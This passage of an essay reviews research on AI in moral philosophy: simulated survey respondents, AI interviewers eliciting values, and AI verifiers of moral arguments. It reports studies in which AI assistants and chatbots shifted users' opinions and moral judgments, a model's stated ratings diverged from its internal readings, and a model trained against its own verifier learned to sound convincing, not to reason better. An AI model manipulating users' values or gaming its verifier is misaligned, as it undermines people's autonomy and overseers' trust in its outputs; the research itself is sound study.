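Some of the new scenarios are very odd (in one, a man stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens), and people disagreed about them much more than about the originals. The models are also old, and the best models of late 2026 can surely distinguish shaving from shaming. But the experiment shows that a near-perfect correlation on familiar cases is weak evidence that a model will predict people's judgments about unfamiliar ones. Ethicists most need people's intuitions about unfamiliar cases, because judgments about familiar ones are often obvious without a survey.

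A high correlation can also hide large errors on the cases it covers. If a model always doubled people's ratings, the correlation would be perfect but nearly every rating would be wrong. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two OpenAI models with 940 people on 60 scenarios. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the scenarios.

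Models also misjudge how opinions vary. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to answer as particular people, given details such as age, education and politics. The questions came from the General Social Survey and a survey of values in 63 countries. They compared the models with simple statistical methods, including a table of the most common answers among people with the same details. On American attitudes, no model did better than tie with the table. On values around the world, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simple methods.

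The models' answers depended far more on people's backgrounds than real people's answers do. Politics explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. So the simulated conservatives resembled each other too closely and differed too much from the simulated liberals. The larger models were at least as bad as the smallest one, and often worse. The models received only a few facts about each person, so richer descriptions might help.

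Models are often least accurate about the people a moral survey most needs to hear from. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that simulated respondents do poorly on rare and idiosyncratic answers, which matter most for studying minority opinions. Suppose a city wants to change its burial rules in a way that would violate a religious duty for 3% of residents. A simulation that left out those residents would be right about the other 97% but useless for the decision, because it would miss the religious objection.

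A model whose moral verdicts match people's may still attribute different motives to the person being judged. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. Earlier work had found that models and people rank the doctor's moral character in the same order according to whether he keeps quiet or reports the fraud, and to whom he reports it. But people more readily suspect mixed motives. On a six-point scale, four Claude models from 2026 rated a doctor who spoke up 0.6 to 1.6 points higher than people did for concern for others, and lower for wanting to harm his colleague. When people explained the whistleblower's behaviour in a parallel story in their own words, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned malice. At most 1% of answers from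 Google's Gemma 4 mentioned it, unless the story gave the whistleblower a grudge.

Wu and Shi also examined Gemma's internal activity, using a statistical tool trained to detect each motive. On a scale where 0 stands for texts about self-interest and 1 for texts about concern for others, the internal reading for a doctor who reported the fraud within the clinic was 0.05, while the model's stated rating was 0.79. Its low ratings for malice did match the internal readings. The model's answers therefore seem to exaggerate virtue but not understate malice.

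A synthetic respondent is supposed to show us what people think, and people are less charitable than the model, even though the model's view may be better. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* also describes experiments in which models favoured inaction even more than people do and, unlike people, leaned toward yes or no depending on the phrasing.

### What a bigger model gains

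Some of these faults may shrink as models grow. Takemoto gave Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, ranging from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The study estimated the same nine effects for each model as for the human visitors. The distance D between a model's effects and the human ones is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so a model that weighed every factor as people do would have a distance of 0.

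The distance fell with size S according to a power law:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Making a model ten times larger therefore multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79, a reduction of about 21%. A hundredfold increase in size cuts the distance by 37%, and halving it takes a model about a thousand times larger, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If developers increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, training compute grows with the square of the size, so halving the distance would take about a million times as much compute.

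Size explains only about half of the variation between models, so choosing a good model of a given size also helps. Models that reason before they answer came closer to people's preferences, and the difference was larger among small models. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, so there was little time for a trend to show. Developers have found many ways to improve models without making them bigger, and some of these may help here too.

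The trend also concerns only the average visitor to a website. A model at distance 0 would have copied visitors' preference for people of high status. It could also match the average exactly without showing how much people disagree, and larger models didn't fix this in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

### A million answers are not a million people

More computing power can be used to collect more answers from models as well as to train bigger ones. If one synthetic respondent costs a fraction of a cent, researchers could afford to survey a million.

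The trouble is that answers from the same model share its mistakes. Split the error in each answer into a part that all the answers have in common and a part of its own. Let r be the correlation between the errors in any two answers, and σ² the variance of each error. When you average n answers, the variance of the average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent answers has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

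m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, m equals n. Otherwise m cannot exceed 1/r, however large n gets, so if r is 0.2, m is at most five.

| Synthetic answers (n) | Effective sample size if r = 0.2 | Effective sample size if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 5 | just under 100 |

These values of r are only illustrations (and this 0.2 is unrelated to the digital twins' 0.2). Running the model more often raises n, which soon stops helping, but doesn't change r. Mixing answers from different companies' models would lower r if they made different mistakes, but Gemma, the four Claude models and five older models from several companies all judged the whistleblower's motives too kindly. Surveys of people have the same problem, because the wording "will die" affects everyone who reads it.

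As with the city's simulated library users, extra answers don't remove the model's bias, and they make a surveyor more certain of a wrong answer. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which the true figure is 40% but the model's answers average 60%. With ten answers, the usual margin of error is wide enough to include the true figure, but with a thousand it is too narrow.

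Their remedy is to work out how many synthetic answers to trust. They take earlier questions that real people have answered and use the first k synthetic answers to each one to calculate a range for the human result. They then increase k until the ranges miss the human results too often. For yes-or-no questions, the largest k before that point measures how many people the model can stand in for. If that number is 40, the surveyor should use only 40 synthetic answers, even if generating a million more would cost nothing.

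### Correcting the model with a few people

It is also possible to use all the synthetic answers and remove their bias. The method is called prediction-powered inference. A surveyor questions a small random sample of people, has a model predict the answers of those same people, and has it predict the answers of many others from the same population. The estimate is

human average − λ × (model's average for the people surveyed − model's average for the others)

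Suppose the city asks 1,000 residents whether future lives should count equally, and 52% say yes. The model uses information such as age and neighbourhood to predict that 60% of them would say yes, and that 62% of 100,000 other residents would. These predictions suggest that the survey happened to reach people slightly less likely than average to say yes. With λ = 1, the estimate is 52 − (60 − 62) = 54%. The model predicts too many yes answers, but this error is in both of its averages and cancels out. The number λ sets how far to rely on the model. A statistician chooses it to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the predictions are worthless, λ will be close to 0, and the estimate will stay close to the survey's 52%.

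How many interviews does this save? When the number of synthetic answers is very large and λ is at its best value, n people count as about

n / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the model's predictions and individual people's answers. With ρ = 0.2, a thousand people count as 1,042. With ρ = 0.35 they count as 1,140, and it takes a ρ of about 0.7 to make them count as two thousand. A ρ of 0.95 would make them count as ten thousand, but the famous 0.95 for GPT-3.5 was a correlation with average ratings across scenarios. For this purpose the model has to predict which people will say yes, and that is much harder.

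The gains in practice have been small. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) uses the method to plan studies that combine people and models. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska's team added 100,000 synthetic decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, the result was at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions. At that rate, a researcher who wanted the precision of 10,000 human decisions would still need nearly 8,900 of them. Another team applied the method to two large social surveys and gained up to 14%.

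A saving of about a ninth is worth having in an expensive survey, though Hullman and colleagues reasonably ask whether, once you have enough people to measure the model's bias, you would be just as happy with the people alone. The method is most useful where interviews cost a lot and small differences matter. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using past surveys to predict which questions a model will answer badly, so that planners can have more people answer those.

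Simulated respondents, like simulated societies, are probably more useful for preparing a study than for replacing one. They can reveal that a question is confusing or suggest which of fifty versions of a case is worth testing on people. Even for this purpose, they produce many false positives. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found effects in up to 83% of the instances where the human studies had found none.

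Better models should raise ρ, but only up to a limit, because the same person often answers the same question differently on different days. No model can predict an answer that the person hasn't settled on. Many residents have probably never thought about whether people born in a hundred years count as much as their neighbours. They will tick a box if the city asks them to, but some would tick a different one after talking through their reasons.

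## Helping people put their values into words

A survey works best when people already have an answer. Suppose a resident ticks "no" when the city asks whether lives a century from now count as much as lives today. An interviewer then asks how she feels about burying nuclear waste that will leak in a hundred years. She finds that she would be ashamed to do it, and after some thought she says she cares about not leaving a mess for other people. She formed this view only after the survey, by trying to explain herself.

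The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gave an influential account of what happens in such cases. It first appeared in a 1976 paper, "Responsibility for Self", according to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. Taylor pointed out that people judge their own desires as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, which he called strong evaluation. It depends on having words for these contrasts, and our sense of what matters is often vague until we find the words. On Taylor's view, finding them partly shapes the value. Once the resident thinks of her concern as not leaving a mess, she may start to worry about public debt as well as nuclear waste. But Taylor also thought that a description can be shallow or self-deceiving, and that a better one can show what it missed.

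Psychologists reached a related conclusion by studying gambles. Suppose one ticket has a 90% chance of winning $10 and another has a 10% chance of winning $90. Both are worth $9 on average. In experiments with pairs like this, many people choose the safer ticket but ask for more money to sell the riskier one. If people were looking up preferences they already had, their choices and their prices should favor the same ticket. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes the view that grew out of such experiments, many of which Slovic ran with Sarah Lichtenstein. On this view, people often construct a preference when somebody asks for it.

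People can still have settled values. Someone who is unsure what a lottery ticket is worth can be quite sure that torture is wrong. Constructed preferences may also be short-lived. Simon (2008) describes two experiments in which people's preferences changed while they were making a decision. The changes disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in the other.

### From an interview to a moral graph

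Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a language model, GPT-4, to interview people and help them articulate their values. They wanted to use the results to train AI systems. They asked each of 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and politics, to pick one of three questions that somebody might ask ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one from somebody curious about the weapons carried by the rioters of January 6, 2021. Participants then told GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

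People often begin with a rule or a slogan. The interviewer then asks what good thing the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. Each time, it asks what the person paid attention to when choosing, looking for criteria that matter in themselves. If you are choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, wanting a place where the two of you can talk intimately reveals something you value, while wanting one that is open does not.

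The model writes these criteria on a "values card" with a title and a short summary, and the person can ask for changes. About 97% of participants got a card. The cards distinguish values that a survey would group together. For example, one person who values honesty might mean matching their claims to the evidence, another might mean avoiding misunderstandings, and a third might mean speaking from the heart when it is hard.

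After merging duplicates, Klingefjord and colleagues had 85 values. GPT-4 then looked for pairs in which one value might improve on the other, and wrote stories about people moving from one to the other. In one story, a parent who wants to instil discipline realises that the point of discipline was to give the child a sense of achievement, and that encouraging curiosity does this better. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser.

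A new value counts as "wiser" only if it makes the old one unnecessary in that context, either by clarifying what was important about the old value or by balancing it with something else that matters. Moving from curiosity to a healthy family life wouldn't count, because that is a different concern.

If most people agreed that a change was a gain in wisdom, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for web pages. A value ranks highly if people judge it wiser than other highly ranked values, so judgments about other values can also raise its rank. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. It rose in the ranking as more judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord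 and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing experts in advance, but only about 13 of those participants had expressed that value.

About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph, even if others had judged another value wiser. Some 70% said they had learned something about other people's values. But participants gave these answers right after taking part, and people can be happy with an interview that credits them with values they don't hold.

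One published transcript shows how this could happen. A participant began by writing that abortion is murder. In answer to the interviewer's questions, she said that she had once thought she was pregnant in college and would have had an abortion, but had since changed her mind as her faith matured. The interviewer then offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The interviewer replied that the card would apply only to her own conversations, and she accepted it "only with fellow Christians". But the card was added without that restriction to a graph meant to guide a model for everybody. Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success at getting beneath ideology, but the interviewer seems to have left out the part she cared about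 most.

The stories have a similar weakness, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the result. A good check would be to write equally persuasive stories in both directions. If people also agreed that a parent became wiser by moving from curiosity to discipline, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's storytelling more than the values themselves.

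### Eighty thousand interviews in a week

The moral graph is now an early example in a larger research programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions meant to keep their meaning as they pass between people, AI systems and institutions, but this work is still mainly a proposal.

AI interviewing has grown much faster. Anthropic first tested an AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals. In December 2025 it invited Claude users to talk about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within seven days. For comparison, the Shoah Foundation's archive of interviews with survivors and witnesses of genocide holds between 52,000 and 59,000 testimonies.

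Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* shows that interviewers no longer need to be scarce. If each conversation took 15 minutes, one human interviewer would have needed about 20,000 hours, or ten working years. However, the study is about hopes for AI, not values in general, and everyone interviewed already used Claude.

The median participant in the moral graph study took 15 minutes, and the process used about 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per person. With a thousand times more compute, the researchers could interview a thousand times as many people at once. A faster model would also shorten the wait for each question, but participants would still need the same amount of time to read it, remember something relevant and decide what they thought.

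In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people chatted with an AI companion about their daily lives for a month. A language model then inferred their values from the chats, and the researchers went through the results with each person in a two-hour interview. The model predicted their answers to a values questionnaire with moderate accuracy, though it overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Some participants liked seeing themselves in a "third-person mirror". Others complained that the model read too much into whatever they had happened to mention.

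By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. This is evidence about how persuasive the model was as well as how accurate it was. A computer could read a month of chats in seconds, but a person would still need a month to have them.

### Whose view comes out

An assistant that helps people express a view may also change it. The early experiments tested this with deliberately biased assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views*, asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with its view, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

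*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* found a similar shift in later experiments with 2,582 people. One of the researchers told Scientific American that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't help.

To study how this happens, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026, *Reactive Writers*) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The assistant typically offered a suggestion after a two-second pause, so writers often started judging its idea before they had finished forming their own, and then built on the assistant's. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. An interviewer that asks a question and waits at least lets the person give their own idea first.

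Conversation can change moral judgments too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to lower the high ratings and raise the low ones. Average ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 where it argued for leniency, and rose from 3.2 to 4.4 where it argued for strictness. Two weeks later they had moved slightly further, to 6.8 and 4.7. Chats about other subjects did not change the ratings, and people found both kinds of chatbot equally likable and convincing. The sample was small. Extreme ratings also tend to drift toward the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this explanation.

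Those chatbots were trying to persuade. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested models instructed to help people think without recommending anything. In the study, 200 Americans wrote advice for people with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in a city where one's partner doesn't want to live. Before writing about their second dilemma, three quarters discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the rest read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

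On a six-point scale, the conversations shifted people's priorities toward personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with the summary. People mainly gave more weight to achievement and power, while their concern for others hardly fell. All three models had similar effects. The difference had almost vanished after the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. People who chatted also spent nearly four minutes longer on the task, so some of the shift may have come from the extra time.

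Even when a person's view stays the same, an assistant can change how it comes across. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI model then wrote a version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit. Writers edited only 23% of the AI versions, and 63% of the time they preferred the AI version to their own. In about half of those cases, they said the AI version reflected their opinion better.

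Readers didn't know which paragraphs AI had helped write, but they rated writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, out of 100, when it had helped. Most writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme. In a follow-up, warning writers about such effects didn't change how often they edited or preferred the AI-assisted text.

Some of this may be an improvement, since clumsy writing can make a firm opinion look hesitant and the AI may have corrected that. But readers also thought the AI-assisted writers were richer and better educated, and it is hard to see how that impression conveys the writers' opinions more accurately.

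### Help or distortion

Suppose an AI interviewer raised the example of nuclear waste, which the resident would never have thought of alone. If a friend had raised it, we would probably call that a good conversation. And if Taylor is right, the resident had no finished value for the interviewer to distort. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise regard a change in someone's values as moral learning if the new value clarifies or balances the old one.

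Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) are more worried, arguing in *Who's in Charge?* that people must discover their values for themselves and that an AI which substitutes its own judgments can disempower them, even when the intention is good. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for users who were handing over their moral judgment, for example by asking whether they were a good person. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. They found no conversation showing that a user's value judgments had become distorted, but such distortion would be hard to detect, because people who don't notice their values changing may express no regret.

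People's approval isn't enough to tell help from distortion. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues, and the writers in Röttger's study approved text that had effects they said they didn't want. Nor is it enough for a change to last. The changes in Teng's experiment lasted two weeks, and the chatbot had produced them by following instructions to push people one way or the other.

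The shifts in Rahman's experiment went in the same direction, which is somewhat suspicious. If the models were only helping people find their own values, we might expect people to move in different directions. But people advising a stranger may at first give too little weight to the stranger's ambitions, and a good conversation would then move most of them the same way.

It would help to randomly assign people to interviewers with different models and leanings, and compare the values they end up with. This would take little compute but a lot of people, because each person can have only one first interview. If the values depended heavily on the interviewer, we should be reluctant to call them the participants' own discoveries. But the comparison wouldn't prove whether the interviewers were helping, since they might agree because they share a bias, or differ the way two wise friends could teach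 you different things. We would also have to look at the reasons that changed people's minds. If nuclear waste is a good reason to care about future people, the resident learned something from the example, whoever thought of it.

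## Producing moral arguments and judging which are good

An interviewer who wanted to change the resident's mind about future people could use arguments other than the one about nuclear waste. A language model could supply thousands of them, on both sides, but someone would have to find out which are good.

Models can write many arguments in parallel, and doing so has become very cheap. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, collected nearly 3,000 moral verdicts from five leading models, each with two or three sentences of reasoning, for about $30. Repeating the experiment takes about an hour. Judging arguments takes much longer. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, rated 951 critiques of philosophical positions by hand, and each rating took about 5 to 15 minutes even for short texts.

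### Spending more on philosophy

Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, argues that philosophers will get better results the more they spend on running AI systems, because there is always another counterexample to look for or another angle to try. He thinks philosophy suits this approach because its questions are so interdependent. A question about what exists may depend on what words mean, what we can know, or even physics. No person can keep up with all those debates, but thousands of AI agents could search them for relevant claims, translate published theories into logic and look for counterexamples.

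Strohmaier admits that no well-documented cases exist of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. He thinks AI has the best prospects in areas such as decision theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief), where a computer can check many of the results. Elsewhere, he expects AI to set out the possible positions and help establish which ones people could hold in equilibrium.

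His argument is strongest where logic alone can establish a counterexample. In ethics, a counterexample is usually a case in which a theory implies a verdict that seems wrong. An AI system could find ten thousand cases in which utilitarianism requires killing somebody, but each counts against utilitarianism only if the killing really would be wrong, and a utilitarian will deny that some of the killings would be.

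Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are already trying to do philosophy on this scale. Their earlier paper, *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, described tools for human philosophers, such as programs that find literature, formalise arguments or imitate an opponent. They deliberately left out systems that do the core philosophical work themselves. Clay now thinks they were too cautious, and *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a working prototype of such a system, called Pensatura.

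Pensatura divides a philosophical question into tasks for AI models, which investigate sources, develop arguments, examine objections and put together an overall answer. It saves their work so that later inquiries can use or challenge it. For each argument, it records the premises and, as a separate claim open to objection, how they support the conclusion. The proof assistant Lean checks the arguments that Pensatura has translated into logic. Pensatura also assesses probabilities and keeps an author's actual argument separate from later improvements to it.

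An example from Cooper and colleagues' dataset shows why it helps to record the parts of an argument separately. The argument is supposed to derive an "ought" from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

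A proof assistant could confirm that the conclusion follows. The dispute is about whether both premises are purely factual. One critique in the dataset is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts scored the critique between 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Another critique is aimed at the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts scored that one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in mid-2025, scored the first critique at 0.9.

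Pensatura uses about 2 billion tokens a day, and Clay expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. If only a thousandth of the current daily tokens went into finished arguments, a person would need about 100 hours to read one day's output. The system therefore has to judge most of the arguments itself, and it could fill up with bad critiques, like the one about Aunt Dahlia, if its models can't distinguish them from good ones. Clay asks other philosophers to help work out what would make such a system's philosophy a success.

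### What a weak verifier can find

A short calculation shows how much the quality of the verifier matters. Suppose every argument has a true quality, Q, and a verifier gives it a score, S. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, so that an argument with Q = 1 is better than about 84% of arguments. Let r be the correlation between quality and score. A perfect verifier has an r of 1, and one that scores at random has an r of 0. If quality and score follow the usual bell-curve pattern (a bivariate normal distribution), then

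Q = r × S + noise

where the noise averages zero whatever the score is. The verifier now scores N arguments and picks the one with the highest score. Let M(N) be the highest value we should expect among N random draws from a bell curve. The winner's score is then M(N) on average, and since the noise averages zero,

expected quality of the winner = r × M(N)

| Arguments (N) | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 1 |
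|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.94 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.46 | 2.92 | 4.86 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.83 | 3.65 | 6.09 |

Picking from a million arguments with a verifier whose r is 0.3 gives a worse result (1.46) than picking from ten with a perfect verifier (1.54). The weaker verifier would need about four million arguments to match that. Because M(N) grows slowly, going from a million arguments to a billion adds only 0.37 to the weaker verifier's result. Doubling r, by contrast, doubles the gain for any N. A verifier with an r of 0.6 does slightly better with a hundred arguments (1.50) than one with an r of 0.3 does with a million.

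It therefore makes sense to spend compute on the verifier as well, for instance by averaging the scores of several. Suppose k verifiers each have the same r, and the correlation between any two verifiers' scores is c. The average score then has a correlation with true quality of

r / √(c + (1 − c)/k)

As k grows, this approaches r/√c. If r is 0.3 and c is 0.25, enough verifiers together reach almost 0.6, nearly double r. But if c is 0.8, as it might be for copies of one model, they stay below 0.34. As with synthetic respondents, extra copies soon stop helping because they share their mistakes.

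The calculation is also too optimistic if the system that writes the arguments has learned what the verifier scores highly. The highest scores may then go to arguments that score well because of the verifier's errors, and a longer search would find more of them.

### How good the verifiers are

Nobody can measure r directly for moral arguments, because nobody knows how good each argument truly is. The closest substitute is agreement with experts. Cooper and colleagues had AI models rate the critiques, then calculated how often each model put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily when the human scores were further apart. Random scores gave an error of 0.173. A version of GPT-4 from January 2024 did little better, at 0.152, but GPT-5 had an error of 0.080. Newer and more capable models generally did better.

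This is encouraging, though the models may have succeeded partly by recognising styles. The researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, while those written by models were more often weak, so a model could do quite well without understanding the arguments. *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 tests of skills such as finding arguments in a text and writing new ones, found that assessing the quality of arguments was the hardest skill for language models.

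Another approach is to break good reasoning into criteria that a computer can check. For *MOREBENCH* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for responses to 1,000 dilemmas. One such criterion is naming a particular person whom the decision would affect. An AI model then checked which criteria other models met in their written reasoning. On average, they met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing moral considerations against each other logically. Scores correlated only weakly with popularity among users and with performance in mathematics, programming and general reasoning (−0.245 to 0.216). The largest model in a family often did worse than a smaller one.

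The evidence does not establish that moral reasoning is a separate ability. The researchers suspect that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would lower their scores. With only 14 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

Checklists are least reliable for the most important criticisms. *Into the Unknown* (2026) compared checklist assessments of AI-written scientific papers with scientists' verdicts. The checklists matched all 41 expert verdicts on whether a paper had pursued the question it was supposed to. Most of the criticisms they missed or misjudged required subjective evaluation, and they missed the most in the papers the experts commented on most.

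A verifier can also mistake text that merely sounds like moral reasoning for actual moral reasoning. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and sorted more than 600 answers by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following society's rules, to appealing to universal principles. About 86% of the answers fell into the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. Even the smallest model gave answers like these, and asking models to reason step by step or to play a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

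Kasat and colleagues also report that some models argued at a high stage but chose actions typical of a lower one. That finding is less convincing because Kohlberg's stages describe people's reasons, and someone at any stage could defend either choice. Still, a verifier that rewarded principled language would give nearly all these answers high marks, so its scores would hardly distinguish them.

Human verifiers are also inconsistent. In a three-year study described by Weinberg (2026) in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, 16 philosophers said in interviews that AI does not do real philosophy. But when they rated answers without knowing who or what had written them, they credited the AI with the kinds of originality they associate with human philosophers. The study was small, but it is a good reason to hide the source of an argument from anyone judging it.

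### Thinking for longer

A model can also use compute to think for longer before it answers. This helps a great deal in mathematics and programming, where developers can reward a model whenever its thinking leads to a correct answer. The evidence that it helps in ethics is weak so far.

Madur asked five models about 100 moral scenarios with thinking switched off (or at its minimum) and then on. Turning thinking on changed the verdict in 1% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. It more often changed the moral theory the models said they were applying, in 9% to 19% of cases.

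The five models disagreed about 21 of the scenarios when they answered without thinking. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed about these scenarios without thinking, and 6.7 agreed with thinking. Agreement rose in ten scenarios, fell in four and stayed the same in seven. The increase is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. On four other scenarios, all the models agreed without thinking, but one dissented with thinking.

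Thinking did make some models more even-handed. Madur varied details such as race, nationality or age in ten scenarios. With thinking, the number of scenarios in which these details changed the verdict fell from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Ten scenarios is a very small sample, but more thinking ought to catch this sort of mistake, because the model can compare the cases and check for a reason to treat them differently.

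The experiment tested only light thinking. Claude used 33 tokens on average, hardly more than a sentence, while Qwen used 2,639. A model that thought about the trolley problem for a week might change its answer more often. But Cooper and colleagues found that thinking made little difference to how well models judged critiques. It lowered the error of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 0.098 to 0.112. Their best guess is that developers mainly use mathematics and programming to train models to think, and that the skill doesn't carry over well. If so, better training might solve the problem, but it would require a way to tell when a model has thought well about a philosophical question.

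### Training a model to argue better

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried to train a model to write moral arguments, with the model itself as the verifier. They started with 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a solver to confirm that the two duties in each one conflict. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of each of five moral theories. It then compared every pair of arguments, in both orders, and the researchers rewarded it for writing the ones it preferred. The two rounds of training used more than 87,000 comparisons, which would take a person about seven working years at ten minutes each.

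The verifier was weak but far from useless. The researchers tested it on arguments that people had already rated, and about two thirds of the time it preferred the same argument in both orders. In those cases, it agreed with the human raters 78.5% of the time. Here is what happened to the model after training:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on a hard dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
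| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever side told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's way of framing a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its moral judgment didn't improve and may have got slightly worse. The reward favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature of style the researchers tracked, and the model used them much more after training, so it had partly learned what a good argument sounds like. Its verdicts also became less steady, since it failed to settle on a winner in 47% of the human-rated pairs, up from 34%.

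A bigger verifier might not have solved this. A much larger Gemma model changed its verdict far less often when the order changed, but it agreed with people only slightly more often in the cases it settled (80.4%). The experiment trained only one small model, and only briefly, and knowing the moral of a fable is a narrow test of moral judgment. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about using consistency as a substitute for correctness, which is tempting because consistency is much easier to measure.

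### The strain on referees

Academic philosophy checks papers through peer review, in which editors and referees read each paper and decide whether a journal should publish it. AI has increased the number of papers but not the number of referees.

In Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), the philosopher Max Noichl estimates that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. He ran an AI detector on a sample of 11,957 published papers. He set it to flag 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so false alarms probably explain only about one of the 12 percentage points. A different detector or setting would give a different figure. The estimate also covers any text that seems to have passed through an AI model, which may include arguments that a human wrote and a model polished or translated.

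Published papers are only the submissions that journals accepted. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals and that some referees have used AI to write their reports. Editors of leading journals plan to meet in New York in April 2027 to discuss what to do.

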